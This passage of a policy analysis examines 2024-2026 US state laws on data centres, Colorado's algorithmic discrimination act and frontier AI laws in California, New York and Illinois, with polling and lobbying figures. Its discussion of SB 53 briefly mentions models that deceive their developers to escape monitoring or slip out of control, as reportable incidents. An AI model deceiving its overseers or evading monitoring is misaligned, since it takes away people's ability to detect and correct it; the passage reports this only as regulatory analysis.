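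Costs are easy to assign when equipment serves a single customer. If a utility builds a power station that supplies both a data centre and the nearby towns, regulators have to decide what share of the cost is "fairly" the data centre's, and the utility and the data centre's operator will both have lawyers at the hearing. The Act could therefore protect households well or poorly, depending on how regulators apply it.

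Rules of this kind have support in both parties. The Rainey Center asked voters about Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which it described as requiring technology companies to build their own power plants for their data centres. It found 56% in favour and 14% opposed, with more support from Republicans than from Democrats. The Rainey Center mentioned no drawback in its question, which probably raised support.

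The oversight laws vary more. Alabama's utility regulator now reviews contracts with very large electricity customers, and Idaho limits where data centres can buy water for cooling. Washington ended a tax exemption for replacement equipment in data centres, and Maine excluded data centres from a tax exemption for business equipment. These tax changes reduce a benefit but still allow companies to build, which is a smaller loss for them than a moratorium.

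Illinois shows that a local benefit does not guarantee a law. Its POWER Act would require data centres to report their water and energy use, limit that use and give host communities more information. The bill failed in the spring of 2026 and stalled again in the autumn session, according to CBS News' *Data center inaction* (2026). Environmental groups, unions and the industry were still arguing over water, backup diesel generators and payments to communities. Asked by a reporter which issues were unresolved, the House sponsor answered "everything". One senator then offered a 48-page alternative to the 638-page bill, leaving out much of what was disputed on water and energy. This looks like Wilson's interest-group politics, with organised groups on several sides, and the cheaper duties again seemed most likely to survive.

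### Moratoria in Maine, New York and Texas

A moratorium temporarily stops construction, so it imposes a heavier burden than a new electricity rate. Maine's legislature passed one that would have paused construction of data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it in the spring of 2026, according to Higgins's *In New York, a data center moratorium sparks questions*.

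New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium in early June. In May, Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, had said that nobody was talking about a full moratorium, according to WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026). In June she would not say whether she would sign the bill. On 14 July she issued an executive order imposing her own moratorium, the first in any state, and made it a prominent part of her re-election campaign.

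The order puts a pause of up to a year on projects that use more than 50 megawatts and tells state agencies to study their effects. According to BTPM's *Push still on for more extensive data center legislation* (2026), the legislature's bill has fewer exemptions than the order and would also permanently require data centres to pay special electricity and water rates, fund benefits for nearby communities and get 90% of their energy from renewable sources by 2040. Technology firms strongly opposed the bill. Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed it by 23 November and had until the end of the year to decide, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026).

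Hochul's order gave residents the immediate benefit, a pause, but left out the duties that would have lasted longest and cost companies the most. One legislator who voted for the bill said her order was partly meant to appease people, though he also thought it might be a good move. An order is quicker to issue than a law and easier for a later governor to withdraw.

Abbott, a Republican, changed his mind more abruptly. He said in 2026 that Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centres. PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* describes this as the second statewide pause in the country. Abbott told reporters that the companies had failed to work with state and local governments and had "dug their own graves". But the advocacy group Public Citizen found that Texas was still issuing some permits after the announcement, and the state then had to shut down its automatic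 permit system. Gina Hinojosa, Abbott's Democratic opponent, called it a pause "in name only".

### Local bans

Cities have gone further than states. Dozens had adopted temporary pauses by July 2026, and a handful had banned data centres permanently. In November, the industry lost nearly all the local votes on data centres. Voters decided 41 measures, 21 of them in Ohio, and approved 40, according to Nazzaro and Frazin. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) counted two defeated measures instead of one, and NDTV Profit reported that 43 cities voted for restrictions.

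Olson's problem of organisation is much smaller in a local referendum. A few residents have to get the measure onto the ballot, but everyone else only has to vote, which takes little effort. A company can still pay for advertising, but it can't negotiate quietly with a committee chairman. State legislatures gave the industry many more chances to weaken a bill, and in Maine the governor's veto stopped one.

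However, measures reach the ballot mainly where opposition is already strong, so 40 wins out of 41 does not measure national opinion. A vote on a ban also leaves out compromises. In the AIPI poll, a local ban was much less popular when people could choose a regulated data centre instead.

### What the exit polls asked

In the NBC exit poll, 23% of voters said data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" factor. Seventy-six percent would oppose a new data centre in their community. Two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit.

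CBS News also reported that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but this may not be independent confirmation, because one firm, SSRS, polled tens of thousands of voters for several news organisations (NPR, *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms*, 2026). News reports also tend to leave out the full wording of the questions, and small differences in wording can greatly affect the answers. For example, 49% favoured a data centre in their community when Napolitan News Service (2026) described one as a facility that powers the internet for remote work, education, streaming and smartphones.

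Data centres seem to have been a low priority for voters in other polls. In an NBC poll in October, 3% of voters named AI data centres as the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason. In July, Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) found that 28% of voters chose threats to democracy as their top issue and 27% chose the economy, followed by immigration and healthcare.

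| What the poll asked | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The most important issue facing the country (NBC poll) | October 2026 | 3% said AI data centres |
| How much data centres mattered to the vote for Congress (NBC exit poll) | November 2026 | 23% said crucial, 33% a major factor |
| A new data centre in the voter's community (NBC exit poll) | November 2026 | 76% opposed |
| A data centre within three miles of home (Politico poll) | July 2026 | 41% opposed, 24% in favour |
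| A local data centre, described as powering everyday internet use (Napolitan News Service) | May 2026 | 40% opposed, 49% in favour |

The first two results are compatible, because a voter can name only one top issue but can have several major reasons for a vote. As Reason points out, someone who blames a data centre for her electricity bill may name the cost of living as her top issue. The 3% therefore understates how much data centres mattered. The 56% probably overstates it, because voters can call something a major factor even if it didn't change their vote. The cost of living mattered more. In CBS News (2026), majorities of women, young voters and Latinos called it crucial, while 23% of all voters said the same of data centres.

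The evidence that data centres changed votes is mixed. Most Republicans in the CBS exit poll opposed a data centre in their area but still voted for Republican candidates. In the August survey, opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. That doesn't show that data centres won Democrats votes, because people who were angry about prices might both dislike data centres and want to punish the party in power. Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centres among battleground voters in a poll for the advocacy group Climate Power, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026), but a party can lead on an issue without gaining many votes from it.

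### How much the national swing explains

Democrats who campaigned against data centres won several prominent races. Hinojosa defeated Abbott in Texas. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown defeated Senator Jon Husted, whom opponents attacked for supporting tax breaks for data centre developers. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) also mentions Rebecca Cooke in Wisconsin, and Paige Cognetti, Bob Brooks and Bob Harvie in Pennsylvania.

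But Democrats did well almost everywhere. KJZZ's *See how Latinos, young voters and other demographic groups* (2026) reports that the margin shifted towards Democratic House candidates by 16 points among men and 13 among women from 2024, which implies a national swing of about 14 points. Trump won Ohio by about 11 points in 2024, so a swing of that size would have given Brown a lead of about 3. Brown won by 5, according to ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026). That leaves about 2 points for everything specific to Ohio, including data centres, Husted's record and Brown's earlier time as a senator for the state.

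Texas moved further. Trump won it by about 14 points in 2024, so the same swing would have produced a tie, but Democrat James Talarico won its Senate race by 12 points. Latinos, who make up a large part of the Texan electorate, moved 21 points towards Democrats nationally, which could account for some of the difference. South Carolina also went from an 18-point win for Trump to a Democratic win in its Senate race, although Annie Andrews campaigned on children's online safety and phone-free schools, among other technology issues. A state could evidently swing by more than the national average without a campaign centred on data centres. (These comparisons are rough, since they mix presidential, House and Senate votes.)

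The national result has other strong explanations. About four in ten voters said they wanted to express opposition to Trump, and about six in ten disapproved of his performance, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Adam Kovacevich, who leads a technology policy group, called the election a referendum on Trump and his economy, and described attempts to make it about AI as "wish-casting". Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. Reason suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, so Democrats gained little by attacking them. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more willing to campaign on the issue.

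Data centres probably did not decide the Ohio race, and the evidence from Texas is unclear. But how politicians acted before the election may matter more for policy adoption than how many votes the issue moved. Abbott and Hochul both announced pauses within months of dismissing or resisting the idea, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, also changed his position. They behaved as if many voters might punish them. Safety rules for frontier models have similar support in polls, but it is hard to find a governor who reversed course on them so quickly because of an election.

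### Are these rules AI safety policy?

Most data centre rules are not AI safety policy in any ordinary sense, because a company could comply with all of them and still train a dangerous model. Oklahoma's Act would protect households equally well if a data centre streamed films instead of training AI. New York's order sets a threshold for electricity but none for the capabilities of the models that a data centre trains.

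Data centre rules arguably count as AI safety policies because of their effects and what some voters want from them. CBS News found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good were more likely to oppose a local data centre. They may be objecting to AI as a whole through the only decision about it that their town controls. Frontier models also need a lot of computing power, so rules that delay construction could delay the models too. Brad Carson, who leads a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, called the victory of Hinojosa, who has promised a moratorium, "truly earth-shaking" for AI because so much of the planned construction is in Texas.

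Higgins quotes two people on New York's one-year pause. Sid Jha, who runs a climate risk company, expects data centres to move to states with more favourable rules. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, warns that companies may build them overseas. Their argument is fairly convincing in this case, because a one-year pause in a single state leaves companies plenty of other places to build.

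The argument weakens as more places adopt restrictions, because a company needs a site with enough power as well as a willing government. If Texas stopped construction while Ohio towns were banning it, some projects would probably be late and others would cost more. Companies might still prioritise their most advanced models and cut other uses of computing power. In that case, a shortage of data centres would slow ordinary AI services more than frontier research.

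Relocation matters much less to the people who vote for these rules than to people who want to slow frontier AI. If a data centre planned for Tonawanda goes to Virginia instead, Tonawanda residents still avoid the noise and the demand on their grid, without needing an agreement with Virginia. The move does almost nothing to slow frontier AI.

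## The Colorado AI Act: passed in 2024, cut back in 2026

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American law against discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a flat. It postponed the law in 2025 and replaced it with a much narrower one in May 2026, before any company had had to comply with the original. The harm from such discrimination is as immediate and local as the harm from a data centre, but its victims are scattered and can't easily find each other. Someone who is turned down may never learn that software was involved, whereas residents of Tonawanda knew about the data centre before it was built and could fill a town meeting to protest.

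### What the 2024 Act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, "consequential decisions" about Colorado residents, meaning decisions on education, jobs, lending, housing, insurance, health care, legal services and essential government services. It defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people on the basis of race, age, sex, disability or another protected characteristic. Because the definition included impact, it could cover software that never sees an applicant's race but rejects one group more often because it relies on something that varies with race, such as an address.

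Developers, which build these systems, and deployers, which use them, had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable discrimination. If the attorney general took a company to court, the court would presume that the company had taken reasonable care if it had met the Act's more specific requirements. Developers had to give deployers documents on each system's training data, limitations and testing. Deployers had to run a risk management programme and, at least once a year, assess each system's impact and check that the system was not discriminating. Businesses with fewer than 50 employees could skip the programme and the impact assessments if they met certain conditions, including not training the system on their own data.

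### Why the governor signed it

Legislators passed the bill in four weeks. The House vote was 41 to 22, and the Senate approved the final version 28 to 7 (the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024)). All nine sponsors were Democrats (LegiScan's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024)). The idea came from a more bipartisan group of about 30 state lawmakers that the Future of Privacy Forum had organised, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections*.

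Some technology companies and industry groups, including the Consumer Technology Association, urged Governor Jared Polis to reject the bill (Bloomberg Government, *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes*, 2024). Polis, a Democrat, signed it on 17 May "with reservations". He supported the aim of preventing discrimination but worried about the effect on an important industry (The Colorado Sun, 2024). The law firm DLA Piper (2024) describes two more specific objections. The law regulated the results of using AI "regardless of intent", whereas discrimination laws usually prohibit discriminatory conduct. It also created a "complex compliance regime" for nearly every company that built or used such systems in Colorado.

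Polis signed anyway, partly because of the "long timeline for implementation", according to Route Fifty's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* (2024). The duties would not start until February 2026, more than 20 months later. Polis urged legislators to "significantly improve" the law before then (National Law Review). The delay helped the Act become law, but also gave opponents time to weaken it before anyone had benefited from it.

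### From postponement to replacement

A bill to change the Act failed in the regular session of 2025 under pressure from the technology industry, according to CAID's *State Spotlight* (2026), a review based on a tracker of state AI bills. In a special session in August, legislators postponed the duties to 30 June 2026. Polis then convened a work group of consumer groups, hospitals, school districts, small businesses, large technology companies and venture capitalists. On 17 March 2026 the group released a draft law to replace the Act, with its members' unanimous support.

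Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April to block the original Act, arguing among other things that it violated the First Amendment. On 27 April a magistrate judge granted a joint request to pause enforcement, the National Law Review reports. Legislators introduced the replacement four days later. Within nine days, the Senate had passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6 (the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026)). Polis signed it on 14 May.

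The work group had agreed on its draft three weeks before xAI sued, so the lawsuit did not start the effort to cut back the Act, though it may have hurried legislators. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws came early enough to influence the draft. But Polis had asked for changes on the day he signed the Act, and the legislature had postponed it four months before the order. Federal pressure probably strengthened a campaign that was already succeeding.

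Senator Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader, sponsored both laws. He argued in the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* that people who lose a job or a home to an automated decision "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision", but the new law only partly ensures this.

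### Old and new duties compared

The duties in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

| Subject | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | Reasonable care against discrimination | None |
| Systems covered | Those that assist a decision and could alter its outcome | Those that affect the outcome and are more than a trivial factor |
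| Decisions covered | Eight areas | The same, without legal services |
| Developer's documents for deployers | Uses, data, limitations, tests for discrimination and steps to reduce it | Uses, data, limitations and instructions |
| Public statement on managing discrimination risks | Yes | No |
| Risk programme, impact assessments and yearly checks | Yes, with exceptions for small deployers | No, but companies must keep records for three years |
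| Report to the attorney general after finding discrimination | Within 90 days | No |
| Notice before a decision | Directly to the person where possible | A prominent public notice or link is enough |
| Explanation after a refusal | The principal reasons, and how the system contributed | The system's role, within 30 days, with more detail on request |
| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
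| Enforcement | Attorney general only, with a defence for companies that find and fix violations and follow a recognised risk framework | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the violation |

The 60-day period does not protect companies that break the law knowingly or repeatedly, and it expires in 2030. The new law also helps victims by barring developers and deployers from using contracts to make each other pay for their own discrimination. Hospitals, which were represented in the work group, got a much wider exemption than in 2024. Most of the new duties apply to them only when they make employment decisions, with some separate rules on notices and financial assistance for patients. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for enforcement in the first year and assumed the department would need less than half of one extra employee.

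The biggest loss is the duty to look for discrimination. Suppose a retailer's hiring software rejects 60% of applicants under 40 but 75% of equally qualified applicants over 40. If 1,000 older people apply, the software rejects 750, which is 150 more than at the younger group's rate. None of the 750 can tell whether they are among those 150, and only someone who compares the two groups can find the pattern.

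Under the 2024 Act, the retailer would have had to check for such patterns every year and report any discrimination it found. Under the 2026 Act, each of the 750 can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider the decision, but the retailer does not have to compare the groups. Rejected applicants can still sue under older discrimination laws if they suspect a pattern. Legislators kept the benefits a person would notice and removed most of the preventive ones. This fits the claim about visible benefits, but the duties they kept were also cheaper for companies.

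### Insurance, health care and prices

Colorado had already regulated algorithms in insurance. A 2021 law restricted how insurers could use outside consumer data and predictive models, and required them to test their systems for discrimination and report the results. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or wanted radical changes, according to Jacobson and colleagues. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and it passed on a party-line vote. The people it protected were also scattered and couldn't see whether a model had overcharged them, but the twelve groups testified on their behalf.

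The 2021 law has outlasted the much broader 2024 Act. The 2024 and 2026 laws both treat insurers subject to it as already complying in their insurance business, and the 2026 law lets the insurance commissioner write new rules on what insurers must tell customers. The 2021 law may have lasted partly because it required less. Jacobson and colleagues say its testing and reporting duties have no enforcement. It also covered one industry, which already had its own regulator, so officials did not have to write rules for landlords, banks and employers at the same time.

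Other states also passed narrow laws in 2026. At least six new laws restricted health insurers' use of AI, including in Republican Iowa and Democratic Washington, according to Brennen. States including Republican Nebraska and Democratic Connecticut limited or regulated dynamic pricing, in which software keeps changing what customers pay. Connecticut also adopted rules on automated employment decisions. Illinois, Maryland and New York City already had laws on AI in hiring when Colorado passed its first Act, according to HR Dive.

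Patients are easier to organise around than rejected job applicants. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for treatment knows straight away, and her doctor often has a reason to object too. Dynamic pricing is harder to explain this way, because almost everyone shops and few people know which prices an algorithm has raised. Voters may simply find it easy to imagine paying more than another customer.

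A narrow bill can still fail if it threatens an organised industry. In Colorado, a bill on rent-setting software failed in 2024, and Polis vetoed another in 2025 as too broad. A 2025 bill against using surveillance data to set prices and wages also failed. CAID attributes the pricing bills' difficulties to opposition from the property and software industries.

Broad bills did worst. None of those MultiState counted passed in 2025, and Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination in 2026. The first draft of Texas's bill, in December 2024, resembled Colorado's Act. According to the National Law Review, the version Texas enacted in June 2025 bans developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. The retailer's software would probably be legal under that rule if nobody had meant to disadvantage older applicants.

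### Why the 2024 Act did not last

Vague duties are part of the explanation. A company can't easily know in advance whether it has taken "reasonable care" or which kinds of discrimination are "reasonably foreseeable". But the 2024 Act listed steps that would earn a presumption of reasonable care, and it pointed companies to published risk management standards. The new law also has vague terms, such as "commercially reasonable", and the attorney general's rules to clarify the law were still in draft in September 2026. Companies may mind this vagueness less because the new law usually gives them 60 days to correct a mistake.

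Partisan conflict over civil rights explains less about Colorado than about other states. It fits the party-line vote on Colorado's insurance law in 2021 and the failure of broad bills in Republican states. But a year later, Colorado passed a law on facial recognition with Republican support, including from some vocal opponents of the insurance law. Jacobson and colleagues found that racial discrimination was only one of several concerns in the facial recognition debate, and that six academics gave evidence for the bill. In 2026 a Democratic governor and a Democratic sponsor cut the AI Act back, so Republican hostility to civil rights law can't be the main reason it was cut.

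Organised opposition is a stronger explanation. The 2024 Act put duties on the makers of AI and also on its users, including employers, lenders, hospitals and schools. Jacobson and colleagues' two Colorado cases suggest that users' opposition matters. The insurance bill faced united opposition from the companies that used the software. In the facial recognition debate, the makers got little help from users, and an association of police chiefs even supported a pause on new purchases. Insurers still lost in 2021 despite being well organised, but they were one industry, while the AI Act gave many industries the same reason to complain.

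The Act's beneficiaries were scattered, which made those complaints harder to answer. Consumer groups had seats in the work group and supported its draft, perhaps because they feared ending up with less. No rejected applicant had yet received an explanation under the Act, so nobody could tell legislators what she would lose if they repealed it. The families who campaigned for the deepfake and chatbot laws could describe the harm in detail, while any of the retailer's 750 rejected applicants could at most describe being rejected.

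### What Colorado implies about immediacy

The 2024 Act looks much like the TAKE IT DOWN Act on three of the five dimensions: its benefits would have started as soon as companies complied, would have gone to people in Colorado, and did not depend on other governments. The two laws differ in who gains and who pays. Colorado's beneficiaries were job applicants, borrowers and tenants who often could not know they had been wronged, and the costs fell on a wide range of ordinary businesses as well as technology companies.

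Immediate, local benefits were therefore not enough to keep the Act. CAID reports that three Colorado bills to detect and limit wildfires with AI also offered such benefits and had strong public support, but failed when legislators had to find the money. The Act's history doesn't show how much victims' failure to notice the harm mattered compared with opponents' awareness of the cost, because both were present throughout.

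The new law may help show whether ignorance or organised opposition was the main obstacle. From January 2027, people in Colorado will receive notices that software played a part in turning them down. If ignorance was the main obstacle, some of them are likely to complain, and legislators are likely to come under pressure to restore the duties they removed. If the notices change nothing, organised opposition will look like the better explanation.

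## Frontier model laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois adopted laws meant to prevent catastrophes that may never happen and whose victims could live anywhere, while Colorado was cutting back a law with immediate, local benefits. These frontier model laws are the main counterexample to the claim, but they require much less of developers than SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

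### SB 1047 and its veto

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", such as a biological weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage to infrastructure.

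Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a detailed safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and the attorney general could have sued for damages. A violation that hurt someone or threatened public safety could also have brought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $50 million, or $150 million for a repeat.

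The Senate passed an early version of SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, according to Plural Policy's *Scott Wiener*. Resistance had grown by late August, when the Assembly approved the bill by 48 to 16 and the Senate approved the final version by 30 to 9, even though Wiener had already dropped a proposed state regulatory division and a requirement to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Little of the argument took place on the floor. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists three floor sessions on the bill, totaling 21 minutes.

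OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic won amendments and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Wiener presented the danger as immediate, telling KQED that these were harms "people are trying to perpetrate today", such as shutting down the electric grid or building a chemical weapon.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also thought the bill would apply strict standards to harmless uses of large models, and that it rested on too little evidence about where AI was heading.

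The veto fits the claim well. Newsom pointed out that in the previous 30 days he had signed more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" from AI. So he was willing to regulate AI companies, but rejected the bill whose benefits were the most distant. That bill also imposed unusually heavy duties, so the veto alone can't show whether he rejected it because its benefits were distant or because its duties were heavy.

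### What SB 53 kept and dropped

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published their recommendations in June 2025. In July, Wiener proposed adding transparency duties for frontier developers to his existing bill, SB 53, the Carnegie Endowment reported. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The table compares SB 1047 with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

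| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Published safety plan | Yes, and following it had to amount to reasonable care | Yes, but the developer chooses the standards |
| Ban on releasing unreasonably risky models | Yes | No |
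| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No |
| Outside audits | Every year | No |
| Public report on each new model | No | Yes |
| Reports to the state on risks from internal use | No separate duty | Roughly every three months |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for the risk of serious incidents |
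| Checks on large customers by cloud providers | Yes | No |
| Plan for a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes |
| Financial penalties | Up to 30% of training computing costs, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 already included incident reports, whistleblower protection and public computing, so these were not added to SB 53 in exchange for the duties it left out. SB 53 kept the computing plan almost unchanged and narrowed the other two. Its main additions were public reports on new models and confidential summaries of risks from models that a developer uses internally.

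The definition of an incident also became much narrower. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a model that acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures somebody. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Developers therefore do not have to report most near misses, which a regulator would want to study before a catastrophe happens.

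The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists further concessions that Wiener made during 2025. An earlier draft would have required outside audits from 2030, protected contractors who reported dangers, and allowed penalties of up to $10 million. Its main duties would also have applied to developers with revenue above $100 million instead of $500 million. The maximum penalty for one violation is now 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

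Even so, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, another industry group, opposed the bill, and three more trade associations opposed it unless Wiener made further changes. Anthropic supported it, along with unions, civil society groups and AI safety organisations. The Senate had passed SB 53 by 37 to 0 before Wiener added most of the duties on developers. The vote on the final version was 29 to 8.

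SB 53 does not resolve Newsom's main written objection to SB 1047, which was that it could miss small, specialised models. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and puts most of its duties on the richest companies, so it can miss those models just as easily. The expert group may have satisfied his demand for evidence, but the most obvious difference between the bill he vetoed and the one he signed is how much each required of developers.

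SB 53 can still be useful because a developer must follow the plan it publishes, so the attorney general can enforce promises that used to be voluntary. But this also gives developers a reason to promise less. A promise to "consider appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a commitment to delay a model after a failed test. The law partly guards against this by requiring large developers to publish any major change to their plans, with a justification, within 30 days.

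### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Like SB 1047, this version would have stopped developers from releasing models that posed certain risks. Governor Hochul signed it on 19 December, eight days after President Trump's order against state AI laws, but on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026 and brought New York "neatly into alignment with California", according to IAPP's *The new frontier*.

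Months of negotiations, heavily influenced by industry, removed an audit requirement from New York's RAISE Act, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* found that the act and California's SB 53 ended up with largely identical scope, though New York also set up an office to oversee developers. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, Mondaq reports.

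Illinois's SB 315 includes the yearly independent audits that California and New York had both dropped. Its adoption is therefore harder to explain than that of the other two laws, which governors seem to have accepted once sponsors removed the expensive parts. The Illinois House passed the bill by 110 to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5 (Broadband Breakfast, *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require such audits (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

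Illinois's audits are less demanding than those in SB 1047. An Illinois auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety plan, whereas SB 1047's auditors would have checked whether it met the state's requirements, including the duty to take reasonable care. An Illinois company could promise to test each model for help with biological weapons, set the threshold for danger so high that no model would ever reach it, and still pass the audit by running the tests. The audits also start later than other parts of the law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the disclosure and whistleblower rules apply from January 2027, but the safety plans and audits only from January 2028. This gives opponents time to weaken the law before anyone has carried out an audit, as they did with Colorado's Act.

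California returned to auditing on 9 September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a framework for independent auditors of AI systems. Under AB 1405, auditors who enrol with the state must describe their procedures in enough detail for others to assess them and follow widely recognised industry standards, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)*. Rules for auditors do not oblige developers to hire one, but they would make it easier for a later law to require it.

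| Law | Signed | In effect | Outside audits of developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Dropped before passage |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025, amended March 2026 | January 2027 | Removed in negotiations |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | Every year from 2028 |

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three laws as apparently coordinated on purpose. All three states had Democratic governors, but Illinois's unanimous House vote included Republicans, which suggests that legislators in both parties can support a frontier law when the companies it mainly targets aren't fighting it.

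### Why leading developers came to support these laws

The leading developers already did much of what the laws require. According to SB 53's findings, the major companies had voluntarily published safety plans, though not all of them reported consistently. Suppose one developer already spends $10 million a year on safety plans and reports, and its rival spends nothing. A law requiring this work of both would add $10 million a year to the rival's costs and nothing to the first developer's. The first developer would therefore have a commercial reason to support the law, though it may also believe in it.

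Companies also want to avoid fifty different sets of rules. A developer that expects states to regulate it anyway is better off if their laws are similar. Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, reports that industry lobbyists urged Illinois legislators to help create a "de facto" national standard by following California and New York. The industry was divided, however. The NYU Stern Center says that Illinois faced a fierce technology lobby, but Anthropic and OpenAI were not part of it.

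California's law also suits large developers because it prevents cities and counties from adopting their own rules on catastrophic risk, and because the state can let a developer meet its incident reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes a voluntary industry framework designed to fit all three state laws. By the time Illinois legislators voted, a large developer could reuse most of its California compliance work, so the extra cost of complying in Illinois was mainly for the audits.

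*The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), published by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, argues that states should police harmful uses of AI within their borders and leave regulation of the national AI market to Congress. It contends that bills like those in California and New York risk violating the Constitution because their costs to the rest of the country far outweigh their local benefits.

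This argument would put frontier laws at a disadvantage. If a court weighs the burden on other states against the benefits at home, a law that mostly protects people elsewhere will look worse than one that protects only residents, even if it does more good overall. Olson predicted that governments would neglect benefits that spill over their borders, and this legal test could stop even a government that wanted to provide them. California can reply that its own residents would also suffer in a catastrophe and that it is regulating companies on its own territory, where Newsom counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

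That concentration of companies makes SB 53 a stronger counterexample. California bears an unusually large share of any economic cost, while most of the people the law protects live elsewhere. A state that cared only about its own residents would seem to have strong reason to leave regulation to others. But no other state can reach as many developers with one law, so California could be more confident that its law would make a difference.

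### The money on both sides

Money in this dispute came from both sides in the 2026 midterms, although Olson's theory implies that it would come almost entirely from the companies that regulation would burden. Public First, a network of political committees that favours stronger safeguards, spent more than $63 million by its own count, NDTV Profit reports. Its funders include Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation that overrides state laws, spent at least $54 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

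These totals add up to more than $117 million, but an independent tracker that Stan cites counted only $79 million. The tracker covered House and Senate seats, while the networks also spent elsewhere, including over $2 million from Leading the Future on the race for governor of Florida, which may explain some of the difference.

Public First's funding partly supports Olson's theory, since it came from some very rich people who cared enough to pay for a shared benefit, rather than from millions of people who each wanted a little more safety. Olson's formula allows this if one member's share of the benefit exceeds the entire cost. Anthropic may also gain commercially from rules that its rivals find harder to meet.

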